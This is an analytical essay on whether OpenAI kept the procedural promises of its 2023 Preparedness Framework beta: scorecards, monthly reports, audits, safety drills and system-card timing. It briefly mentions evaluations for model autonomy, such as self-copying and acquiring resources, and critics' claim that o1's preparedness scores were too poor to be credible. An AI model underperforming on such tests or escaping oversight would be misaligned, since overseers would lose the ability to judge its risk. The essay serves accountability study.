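# The procedural promises in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework and whether they were kept

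## What the 2023 framework promised

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. By 2023 the company believed that misuse of its coming models could bring increasingly severe risks, and it wanted a written method for spotting those risks early and deciding how to respond. It published this method in the 27-page *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023. This first version, the beta framework, stayed in force for about 16 months, until OpenAI replaced it with a rewritten text, version 2, on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

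The beta contains two kinds of commitments. Thresholds bar OpenAI from releasing or further developing a model that is too dangerous. Procedural promises commit the company to steps such as tests, reports, audits and rehearsals, and most of them apply whether or not any model is dangerous. The thresholds depend on someone measuring the model properly and telling the right people, and the procedural promises cover this measurement and reporting. Public discussion in 2023 focused mostly on the thresholds.

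### Where the framework came from

In July 2023, OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust at the White House. On 26 October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) reported its progress in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. The company said it was developing a Preparedness Framework and setting up a Preparedness team. The framework would cover evaluations of the company's most capable models and establish "a governance structure for accountability and oversight".

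Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had already published a comparable policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI avoided that name, reasoning that a model's abilities can jump without any large increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its lead investor, and either company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI planned to use the lessons in designing the new framework. But the board covered only deployment, not earlier decisions such as whether to train a model.

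In November 2023 OpenAI's directors abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with them. *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* (Nover) recounts that employees and Microsoft pressed for his return and the board gave way. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Taylor and Summers were still overseeing a review of the affair on 8 December, according to a note that OpenAI (2023) added to its announcement of Altman's return. The company published the beta ten days later.

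The firing does not explain why the framework exists, since OpenAI had announced the project three weeks earlier. Aleksander Mądry, the head of the Preparedness team, told Bloomberg that the team had worked out the details over a couple of months and that much of the document formalized what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI also described the framework as one more way of meeting the July commitments. Several outlets nonetheless connected the framework to the firing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* presented the document as another sign that the company was empowering its directors, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described OpenAI as "retrenching after its November leadership shakeup".

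The crisis may still have shaped the passages on governance. On 6 December, twelve days before publication, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) outlined the framework for a forum in the US Senate. The outline has the same five elements as the published text, often in the same words. It mentions "regular reports" and an internal advisory body, but it leaves out the board's power to reverse decisions, outside audits of test results and safety drills, all of which are in the 18 December version. Since the statement was a two-page summary, these omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI added the provisions late, and the public record does not show whether it did.

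### The thresholds, in brief

OpenAI limited the beta to catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN);
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
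- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or conduct AI research.

A model receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each category. In the CBRN category, for instance, a model is rated medium if it meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat, and high if it gives the same kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course.

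Each model has two risk scores per category, one without safety measures (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation). OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and to continue developing it only if that score was high or below. It also promised to tighten security against theft of the model once the pre-mitigation score reached high.

OpenAI distinguished these rules, which it called "safety baselines", from its "procedural commitments". It was still using the second phrase 14 months later. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, written for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had "established a governance structure to uphold procedural commitments". This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the procedures were only a sketch from the start.

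### Who was to do what

Four actors share the work. The Preparedness team does most of it: research, evaluations, monitoring, forecasting and the upkeep of the results. Mądry led the team while on leave from a professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (Its present status is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, and a company spokesperson denied this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

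The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal committee, with members from across the company, that weighs evidence from the Preparedness team and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair in consultation with the board, and the chair makes any final decision on the group's behalf. The SAG has no veto, and OpenAI stated "for the avoidance of doubt" that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster".

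In the beta, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes all decisions by default. The board of directors oversees how leadership applies the framework, receives documentation without having to ask for it, and may reverse a decision or order a different course.

OpenAI gave two hypothetical examples of this process, and the first shows more clearly how the procedures put the thresholds into effect. The sequence depends on the Preparedness team's monthly report, which raises the pre-mitigation risk level for persuasion to high for a newly trained model. The SAG chair accepts the evidence, which triggers the rules on deployment and security. The team and the SAG agree on safety measures, leadership approves them, and the board, which has received all the documents, lets the decision stand. Testing continues on the model with and without its safety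 measures. Before release, an outside auditor confirms that the measures have reduced the risk to medium.

In urgent cases, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process a report immediately. Any team that wanted to amend the beta framework had to submit the proposed wording with a summary of the evidence for and against the change. The case then went through the SAG to leadership like any other.

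### The eleven procedural promises

The table lists the procedural promises in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The last column gives the words or omissions that make each one less binding. "BoD" in the quotations means the board of directors.

| No. | Promise | Wording | Who owed it | How often | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scorecard | "a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" | Preparedness team | "Frequently", "regularly" | No fixed interval |
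| 2 | Repeated testing | "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | Preparedness team | Before, during and after training | "as often as needed" |
| 3 | Testing of fine-tuned versions | "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Preparedness team | As part of pre-mitigation testing | None |
| 4 | Search for unknown risks | "continually run a process for identification and analysis" | Preparedness team | Continually | No required output |
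| 5 | Forecasting | "forecasting potential changes to catastrophic risk levels" | Preparedness team | No interval | Early warnings "as needed" |
| 6 | Monthly report | "a monthly report (sent to the SAG, Leadership and BoD)" | Preparedness team | Monthly | SAG chair, leadership or board "can adjust this cadence as needed" |
| 7 | Internal visibility of decisions | "documented and visible to the BoD and within OpenAI" | No specific team | Standing duty | "with redactions as needed" |
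| 8 | Rotation of the SAG | "SAG membership will rotate yearly" | Leadership, which appoints the members | Yearly | Leadership "might choose to re-appoint someone" |
| 9 | Independent audits | "audited by qualified, independent third-parties to ensure accurate reporting of results" | Preparedness team, with the Trustworthy AI team | No interval | "at a cadence specified by the SAG", or on request |
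| 10 | External access | "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | No specific team | At model releases | No minimum amount of access |
| 11 | Safety drills | "the SAG will call for safety drills" | SAG calls them, Preparedness team manages them | Yearly | "at a recommended minimum yearly basis" |

Only three of the eleven promises set a schedule: the monthly report, the yearly rotation and the yearly drill. Each has a clause that lets OpenAI depart from the schedule, so an outsider cannot establish a breach just by counting months. How much such a clause should count in judging whether OpenAI kept its word is a separate question.

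The testing promise (no. 2) has a different kind of trigger, since OpenAI committed to run tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. OpenAI didn't define the term, which measures how much computation went into a model, adjusted for gains from better algorithms, so that a more efficient training method counts as extra hardware. This threshold is the closest the list comes to a number that someone with the company's training records could check.

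Promise no. 3 is unusually demanding. In an ordinary test, evaluators ask a finished model dangerous questions and record its responses. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to train models further on the dangerous task itself, without safety measures, and then test them. The purpose was to learn about the "worst known case", meaning what a determined misuser might get out of the model. The clause is not qualified by "where practical" or "as needed", although its paragraph opens with the softer "we want to ensure".

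The scorecard (no. 1) was to show the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk level for every tracked category. The beta, which took effect the day it was published, has only a sample scorecard, with invented ratings and "X%" in place of test results. The sample includes a row for "unknown unknowns", the risks that OpenAI had not yet thought to track.

The audit clause (no. 9) lets the auditor either reproduce OpenAI's findings or review whether its methodology is sound. Either way, the auditor checks OpenAI's own reported results and the safety measures that go with them. External access (no. 10) is a different promise, under which outsiders can probe a model without checking anything the company has reported. Both invented examples add a condition that is not in the audit clause: an outside audit takes place "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". That was a real worry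 in December 2023, since hardly anyone outside the laboratories had experience of testing models for catastrophic risk. But the wording leaves the company to decide whether a good enough auditor exists.

Safety drills (no. 11) were meant to prepare OpenAI for emergencies that move too fast for the ordinary chain of reports. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practicing default responses to foreseeable scenarios. It also wanted to stress-test those responses "against the pressures of our business or our culture".

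The framework groups audits, external access and drills under the heading "Accountability". A sentence at the end applies the standard decision process to all of them, in which the SAG chair makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can overrule. The people whose conduct an audit would examine therefore also make the initial decision about it, which stands unless the board steps in.

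In the accountability clauses, OpenAI did not promise to publish anything, including audit reports, auditors' names, or notices that drills had taken place. The clause on internal visibility (no. 7) covers "any audit trails" from these measures, but its audience is the board and OpenAI's staff. The monthly report has three recipients, all inside the company.

OpenAI's launch web page, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length (thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*), worded some of these promises differently. OpenAI wrote there that it would "expect to have audits", which is weaker than "will be audited". It said the Preparedness team would conduct "regular safety drills", without saying they would be yearly, and that testing would be triggered by every doubling of effective compute during training. It also wrote "we plan to share updates externally", which the accountability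 clauses do not say. This is a weak promise, since it doesn't specify the kind of updates, but it is the closest OpenAI came at the launch to telling the public that it would hear how the procedures were going. Where the page and the full document differ, the full document is the better standard because it is the policy, while the page promoted it.

### How people received it

Most news reports led with the board. Bloomberg opened with the directors' ability to hold back a model that management considered safe. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) called this "veto power" over Altman. Its headline gave the blocking power to the safety team, which could only report and recommend. The article also said outside audits would happen if problems emerged, but the audit clause contains no such condition. Readers who relied on the press could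 easily have misunderstood what OpenAI had promised.

Gizmodo was more skeptical about the board's new role. The directors who left after the crisis included Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were researchers and outspoken advocates of AI safety. Gizmodo described their successors as big fans of Altman with backgrounds in politics and business. This is a fair objection to relying on the board as a safeguard, because the right to overrule the chief executive is worth less if directors are unlikely to use it, but it has no bearing on whether the reports reached the board.

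Mowshowitz reviewed the framework almost clause by clause and was more positive than expected. He was "very happy" that it existed, but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were far too high. He praised OpenAI's commitment to test at every doubling of effective compute, since Anthropic had committed only to testing at every fourfold increase. He criticized the decision structure because no one below leadership could stop a release, and wanted a risky deployment to require the agreement of all four actors. He compared the arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it. He also suggested including some people from outside the company in the advisory group.

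Mowshowitz wrote that the promise of drills, audits and outside updates "works if you mean it, easy to ignore if you don't". He also regretted two gaps that affect any later check of the company's conduct. OpenAI had published a sample scorecard instead of the actual scores of GPT-4 Turbo, its best model at the time, and it had not committed to publishing the detailed reports it planned to write.

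## How to tell whether a promise was kept

To judge any of the eleven promises, a reader has to work out what OpenAI was required to have done by April 2025, separate that from what was optional, weigh the evidence, and then decide whether the promise was kept. The order matters because a reader who starts with the evidence can easily find a breach of a promise that OpenAI never made.

### Step 1: what fell due

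The beta framework was in force from 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025, just under 16 months. If the first monthly report was due one month after publication, the fifteenth was due on 18 March 2025, and OpenAI replaced the framework three days before the sixteenth was due. At least one safety drill was due by 18 December 2024, the end of the framework's first year. OpenAI replaced the framework about eight months before a second was due.

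The due date for the SAG's yearly rotation is harder to determine. In December 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was still creating the group, so the first year presumably began when leadership appointed the first members. If leadership appointed them after mid-April 2024, no rotation was due before the beta ended.

The testing promise is tied to doublings of effective compute, not to dates. Reaching ten times the effective compute of the last model tested takes three full doublings (to two, four and eight times), so it would require at least three rounds of tests.

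Proof that the drills and monthly reports were done would be in internal files, because both were internal work. OpenAI does publish many of its test results in system cards, the documents that report a model's safety testing.

### Step 2: duties and choices

Most of the promises pair a firm verb with a loose qualifier, so judging them requires checking what the qualifier applies to. In the drill clause, the SAG "will call for" drills, and "recommended" applies only to the yearly interval. OpenAI could therefore offer some defense for holding a drill in the fourteenth month, but not for holding none. Switching from monthly to quarterly reports would be within the rules if the SAG chair, leadership or the board decided on it, but missing a report through neglect would not.

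The audit clause gives the SAG the most freedom. Audits "will" take place, but the SAG decides how often, with no maximum interval. OpenAI would clearly breach the clause by skipping an audit that the SAG had scheduled. It would also breach the clause if the SAG never set a schedule and nobody requested an audit, because the SAG may choose only the timing of audits. A schedule with a first audit in 2030 would comply with the clause's wording but defeat its stated purpose, "to ensure accurate reporting of results".

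An outsider can't distinguish these cases, since in all of them OpenAI publishes results and no auditor appears, but the number of published results matters. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, lists six releases with published preparedness findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A company could reasonably publish one set of findings before its first audit, but publishing six without any audit would be very hard to reconcile with the word "will", whatever the SAG had scheduled.

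### The "living document" defense

OpenAI could answer that it never meant the wording to bind so tightly, since it labeled the framework a beta and described it as a "living document". At the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the document but called it "not done". Mowshowitz was glad of the beta label and observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to have a complete policy. The defense is reasonable up to a point, because if critics punish a company for every missed detail of a first version, other companies have a reason to publish nothing.

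The tentative language in the beta is mostly about the thresholds. OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative" and said it intended to update that section frequently. It put no such warning on the governance section, which contains the promises of reports, audits and drills. The beta also had an amendment procedure, so OpenAI could have changed the text if it had decided that yearly drills were a bad idea.

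OpenAI also treated the framework as binding in public. Its launch page, which Mowshowitz quoted, said "we are adopting the initial version". *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's February paper for the Paris summit, called the framework a living document that "guides the safe deployment of our most advanced AI ...". OpenAI described the deployment threshold as the rule "currently" in force and announced a revision for later that year.

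A document that can change still applies until it is changed, and OpenAI evidently saw no conflict in this. It was free to rewrite its promises for the future, but this does not excuse ignoring them before the rewrite. The beta label does justify some patience about the early months, when the company was still setting up the Safety Advisory Group and building its tests.

### Step 3: weighing the evidence

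The evidence comes in five grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Published artefacts**, such as scorecards and system cards. Anyone can check their dates and contents.
2. **Company statements.** OpenAI answers for them in public, but outsiders can rarely verify them.
3. **Survey answers.** These are company statements too, but someone else wrote the options, which may not match the wording of the promise.
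4. **Insiders' accounts.** They can cover matters on which the company publishes nothing, but they often rest on one person's memory of one part of the organization.
5. **Silence.**

A company benefits from saying that it kept a promise, so its admission that it broke one deserves more weight than its place in this ranking suggests.

The lack of a public record is stronger evidence that OpenAI broke a promise when keeping the promise would probably have left one. Suppose that, before we search, there is a 50% chance that OpenAI kept a given promise. If it promised to publish a document, and outsiders would find such a document 95% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it promised to send its board a confidential report, and outsiders would hear of such a report only 10% of the time, then hearing nothing lowers the probability only to about 47%. These figures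 are invented, but any plausible ones would show the same contrast.

OpenAI did not promise to announce audits or drills, but it had a motive to, especially when listing its safety work for governments. The February 2025 update covers outside testers, penetration tests, bug bounties and even a hackathon on clean energy. It mentions no safety drill, no audit of scorecard results and no monthly report to the board. The omission is fairly good evidence that the drills and audits did not happen, but little evidence that the monthly reports didn't, since few companies would think routine paperwork worth mentioning.

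### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, has questioned OpenAI directly about such matters. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), an expert panel graded seven AI companies using public documents and a survey of the companies.

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Its president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, said in the institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that the results showed self-regulation "simply isn't working", and called for binding standards. This outlook could influence the choice of questions and panelists, but it matters less for the answers, which the institute publishes in full.

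Most of the questions are multiple choice, with space for comments. Companies may skip any of them, and the institute asks them not to share confidential information, so the survey is a poor way to learn about internal reports. Participation is also incomplete. In mid-2025, only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI responded.

One question asks how far the company has put its safety framework into practice, and tells it to pick the highest option that is accurate. There are four:

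- no official framework published;
- published, with "Implementation in progress";
- substantially implemented, meaning that most of the policies, processes and safeguards are fully in operation;
- fully implemented.

OpenAI chose "Implementation in progress", which under the instructions means that it was not prepared to say that most of its framework was in full operation. The answer is credible because giving it was against OpenAI's interest, but it almost certainly concerns version 2 and provides little evidence about the beta. Version 2 was ten weeks old when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 24 June 2025, and a company could hardly have put a new framework fully into practice by then.

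The next edition supports this reading. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, OpenAI gave the same answer and noted that it had published version 2 in April and had since put in place safeguards for high biological and chemical risk, first used with ChatGPT Agent in July. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI chose "Implementation in progress" for the third time, without a note. Version 2 was by then more than a year old, so its newness no longer explained the answer. Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind described its own as fully implemented.

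Companies seem to apply different standards, so we can't safely conclude that OpenAI was the slowest of the four. In mid-2025 Zhipu also ticked the option for a published framework, although in the same edition the institute urged it to publish the one it had promised. A year later the company, now called Z.ai, answered that it had no official framework. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. It also makes mistakes. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's answer to a question about model versions repeats Google DeepMind's word for word, including a discussion of "3.1 Pro", a Google model. OpenAI's answer on implementation is unlikely to be a similar mistake, because it matches the two earlier editions.

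The survey's narrower questions are more useful for judging individual promises. For example, OpenAI said it had not tested versions of its flagship model fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. On emergency drills, it described its response plans but did not tick the box for a drill. The survey also covers access for outside testers.

### What framework scores measure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also scored the texts of twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rates each text from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's overall score of 33% was second to Anthropic's 34%, and the median was 18%.

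| Dimension | OpenAI | Median of twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 20% |

These scores are for what a company wrote, which in OpenAI's case was version 2 of the framework, not the beta. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less than it documents. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They write that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies do more than they document and which do less.

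The scoring method also favors firm wording, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". This is sensible for a study of texts, but it means that a company that makes firm promises and breaks them can outscore one that makes vague promises and keeps them. OpenAI's rank is therefore no evidence that it kept its word. The C for "Safety Frameworks" in the institute's mid-2025 index is not a separate check, since that grade also rates published frameworks and rests on an analysis by SaferAI.

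### Step 4: the verdict

Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes. The cases in the table are hypothetical and show where the boundaries lie.

| Verdict | When it applies | Hard case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | OpenAI did what the clause says | After a year, leadership reappoints one SAG member and replaces the rest | Kept, since the clause allows for continuity. Reappointing everyone would not be a rotation |
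| Partly kept | OpenAI did it in part, or late | The first drill takes place in the fourteenth month | Partly kept. The yearly interval was only "recommended", but OpenAI chose it |
| Lapsed | The promise was in force, and there is no sign that OpenAI carried it out | No audit is on record, but a secret one is conceivable | Lapsed until evidence appears, because OpenAI could have named an auditor without revealing the findings |
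| Dropped | OpenAI removed the promise from the text | Version 2 keeps an activity but deletes its schedule | Only the schedule is dropped |
| Unverifiable | Outsiders have no way of knowing | A former employee remembers one monthly report | Unverifiable. One report shows that the practice existed, not that all 15 went out |

People will argue most about whether to call a promise "lapsed" or "unverifiable." A promise is lapsed if keeping it would probably have left public evidence and OpenAI has not produced any. Otherwise, a promise with no public evidence is unverifiable, because the evidence may be missing due to ordinary confidentiality rather than neglect.

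"Dropped" means that a promise is absent from the framework's text after 15 April 2025. The label does not show whether OpenAI kept the promise during the 16 months before, because OpenAI may have followed it until the day it deleted it or ignored it from the start. A promise can therefore need a separate verdict for each period. A drill in 2026, for example, would count in OpenAI's favor for 2026 but would not make up for a missing drill in 2024.

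## The scorecard and the publication of results

The scorecard is the easiest of the eleven promises to check, because OpenAI published parts of it with dates attached.

### How the scorecard was meant to work

In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" of the current risk in each tracked category. The Preparedness team would run the same tests on a model with and without its safety measures.

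The sample scorecard in the beta is a table with two columns of ratings, followed by a list of test results for each tracked category. In the autonomy tests, for example, the imaginary model can buy extra server space without mitigations but fails with them, so its rating drops from medium to low. OpenAI labeled the sample "illustrative", so it did not commit to this exact layout, but it explicitly promised ratings for every category before and after mitigations.

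OpenAI also expected the ratings to change. The Preparedness team would collect test results, reports of misuse and the findings of outside testers. In OpenAI's hypothetical example about persuasion, the rating rises before anyone outside the company can use the model. A scorecard that worked this way would cover unreleased models as well as released ones and stay current.

### Whether OpenAI promised to publish it

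OpenAI did not say in the beta framework that it would publish the scorecard. It used the verbs "maintain", "update" and "track". The visibility clause covers only the board and staff, and the monthly reports that were to carry new ratings stayed inside the company. If the scorecard was a management tool, OpenAI could have kept its promise without showing any ratings to outsiders.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety commitments, disagreed. In *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had committed to a public scorecard. His best evidence is the beta's table of contents, which describes the scorecard section as the place "in which we will indicate our current assessments of the level of risk". The document is public, so a section containing current assessments would be public too. Stein-Perlman added that nothing in the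 text suggested otherwise. This goes a little too far, since the visibility clause suggests an internal audience, although it doesn't rule out a wider one.

OpenAI's later behavior supports Stein-Perlman. When it launched a smaller model called GPT-4o mini in July 2024, OpenAI said it would share details of outside testing in the "forthcoming GPT-4o system card and Preparedness scorecard". In August, it introduced that system card by saying it was publishing it "together with the Preparedness Framework scorecard".

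OpenAI strongly implied that it would publish the scorecard, but did not explicitly say so. The description of the scorecard section is hard to explain if OpenAI always meant to keep the ratings private. Publishing the ratings does not prove that OpenAI felt obliged to, since a company can publish more than it has promised.

Two other commitments make this dispute less important. In the White House commitments of July 2023, which Stein-Perlman also cited, OpenAI agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports were to include safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, to the extent that disclosure was responsible. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the best available in July 2023, such as GPT-4. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4o did not qualify, but it cited the commitments as a reason for publishing the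 GPT-4o card.

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial secrets.

Neither commitment mentions a scorecard or sets a deadline, but they did oblige OpenAI to publish its test results for important new models, whatever the beta implied. The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI also had to publish a table of ratings by category, before and after mitigations, and keep it up to date.

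### The 87-day delay for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first flagship model that OpenAI launched under the beta framework. OpenAI announced it on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which contained a single sentence about the ratings: GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories".

This showed that the model met the deployment rule, but not whether it was rated low or medium in each of the four categories. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had not decided between the two ratings in some categories. OpenAI said that more details would follow in a system card.

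The card came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI had begun offering the model's text and image features to free ChatGPT users on launch day.

Stein-Perlman compared archived copies of the launch page and found no scorecard on 24 July but a section headed "Risk Scorecard" on 26 July, labelled "Updated May 8, 2024". As he quoted it, the section gave only an overall rating, which was medium both before and after mitigations. He objected that OpenAI had promised a rating for each category.

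By June 2026 the same section contained a full table, with persuasion rated medium and the other three categories rated low in both columns. OpenAI may have added the table after the criticism, or the archived copies may have failed to display it.

If the date on the label is right, OpenAI had its ratings five days before the launch but did not publish them for more than ten weeks. It needed ratings by launch because the deployment rule depends on the post-mitigation score.

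OpenAI's best defense is that the launch was incomplete. Only text and images were available in May, and OpenAI had said that the card would cover the model's full range of abilities, including speech. Much of the August card is about speech.

But the overall medium rating came from text, which had been available since May. OpenAI rated the voice features low for persuasion. It could have published the text ratings at the launch and added voice later, as a frequently updated scorecard would allow.

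Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for implementing the framework without acknowledging that it was behind. He wrote that admitting this and sharing a plan for catching up would probably have been fine. OpenAI published the scorecard five days after his post, and he then credited it with delivering what it had promised, except for the row for "unknown unknowns", which he had never thought made sense.

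OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives a rating, a one-sentence explanation and test results for each category. It rated persuasion, for example, as only just medium. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and found that the model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

Results like these let outsiders question a rating. In a second post, *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Stein-Perlman noted that one of OpenAI's graphs showed the model clearly helping people with tasks relevant to creating a biological threat. OpenAI had rated the risk in this category low and had not mentioned the improvement in its text. He also wished OpenAI had released some of its hacking tasks, as Google DeepMind had.

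On the launch page, OpenAI rated the model low for the whole CBRN category, but the matching section of the card is headed "Biological Threats" and has results only for biology. The sample scorecard in the beta had also included tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI may have done other tests without reporting them, but the published evidence supports only the biological part of the rating.

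### The later releases

OpenAI published ratings for six more releases before it replaced the beta. The table includes all seven. OpenAI rated all four categories each time, and any category not listed as medium was low.

| Release | Launch | System card | Delay | Categories rated medium | Ratings per category in the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Persuasion | Two on the launch page, one in the card |
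| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | None | CBRN, persuasion | One |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | None | CBRN, persuasion | One |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | None | Persuasion | One |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | None | CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | One |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | All four | One |
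| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | CBRN, persuasion | One |

The table leaves out two releases. GPT-4o mini had no card of its own, and OpenAI relied on its assessment of GPT-4o instead. Sora, a video generator, had a card in December 2024, but OpenAI does not list it among the releases with published preparedness findings.

OpenAI published its cards much more promptly after GPT-4o, releasing five of the next six on launch day. This let news outlets report the ratings immediately, as The Decoder did for o1-preview in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

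The exception is deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it for subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan and said in its February 2025 update that it would publish a system card "before we expand access". It kept this promise by publishing the card on the day it extended deep research to cheaper plans.

However, deep research was the first release that OpenAI rated medium in all four categories, which made it the riskiest of the seven on the company's scale. Customers used it for 23 days before OpenAI published a rating. A limited launch reduces the number of people who could misuse a product, but OpenAI made no exception for limited launches in its scorecard promise.

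A card published on launch day can also describe a slightly different model from the one released. For o1, OpenAI (2024) ran the preparedness tests on what it called a near-final checkpoint, a version saved shortly before the end of training. The company judged that the results still applied because the later changes were small and the underlying model was the same.

Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the tests in the card were not run on the model that customers received, and that o1's scores on many preparedness tests were too poor to be a believable measure of its abilities. He also pointed to o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI released at the same time. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for small changes in formatting, but readers can't check how small the changes were. For o1, the entry "None" in the delay column means that a card was available,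 not that OpenAI had tested the final version for catastrophic risks.

The missing second rating is a clearer departure from the promise. OpenAI put only one rating per category in the scorecards after GPT-4o. The *o3-mini System Card* explains in its text that the ratings are for the pre-mitigation model and that the SAG, to err on the side of caution, gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings. Readers of the text could therefore find both ratings for o3-mini, but someone who looked only at the scorecard could not tell which one it showed.

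The omission did not hide a breach of the deployment rule, since all these models were rated medium or below even without safety measures. But the second column was also meant to show the public whether the safety measures worked. For GPT-4o and o3-mini, the ratings are the same with and without the measures, so the scorecard does not show that the measures reduced risk.

If OpenAI did promise publication, it partly kept that promise for ratings by category. It published them for every major release in the period, but very late for GPT-4o and somewhat late for deep research. It also partly kept the promise of ratings before and after mitigations, since only GPT-4o had a published scorecard with columns for both.

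### Whether a table per launch is a running scorecard

OpenAI promised a "frequently updated" scorecard but published separate tables. There is a good case for accepting these tables as the scorecard. The beta doesn't define "frequently", and OpenAI published seven sets of ratings in the 203 days from the GPT-4o card to the GPT-4.5 card, or about one every five weeks. Ratings for a named model are also more useful to most people than a rating for the whole company, because readers can connect them to a product they use.

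The early months are the main weakness in this case. The GPT-4o card appeared 234 days after the beta took effect, so OpenAI had published no system card with ratings by category for nearly half of the 484 days the beta was in force. Even if OpenAI added the table to the GPT-4o page in late July, the gap shrinks by less than two weeks. OpenAI could have started with GPT-4 Turbo. Mowshowitz regretted at the time that scores for that model were missing.

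The published tables also did not change as the models did. On the GPT-4o page, OpenAI wrote that it would "conduct regular evaluations and update scorecards for our models". In June 2026 the scorecard on that page was still labeled "Updated May 8, 2024", although OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4o since then. Those versions may not have deserved different ratings, but a scorecard kept up to date would have had a new date to show that OpenAI had checked.

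The largest difference is that tables published at launch leave out unreleased models, so the public learns about a risk only after the company has decided to release the model. OpenAI announced o3, a more capable successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and published its card on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Deep research used an early version of o3, so the February ratings gave outsiders some idea of the new model's abilities. But a scorecard of OpenAI's current risk would have included o3 as soon as the company had test results for it.

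For these reasons, the tables are not the running scorecard described in the beta, though they serve part of its purpose. As far as the public could see, OpenAI partly kept its promise of frequent updates. It added new ratings with each major release from August 2024 onward, but it published none in the first seven months and did not visibly revise old ones.

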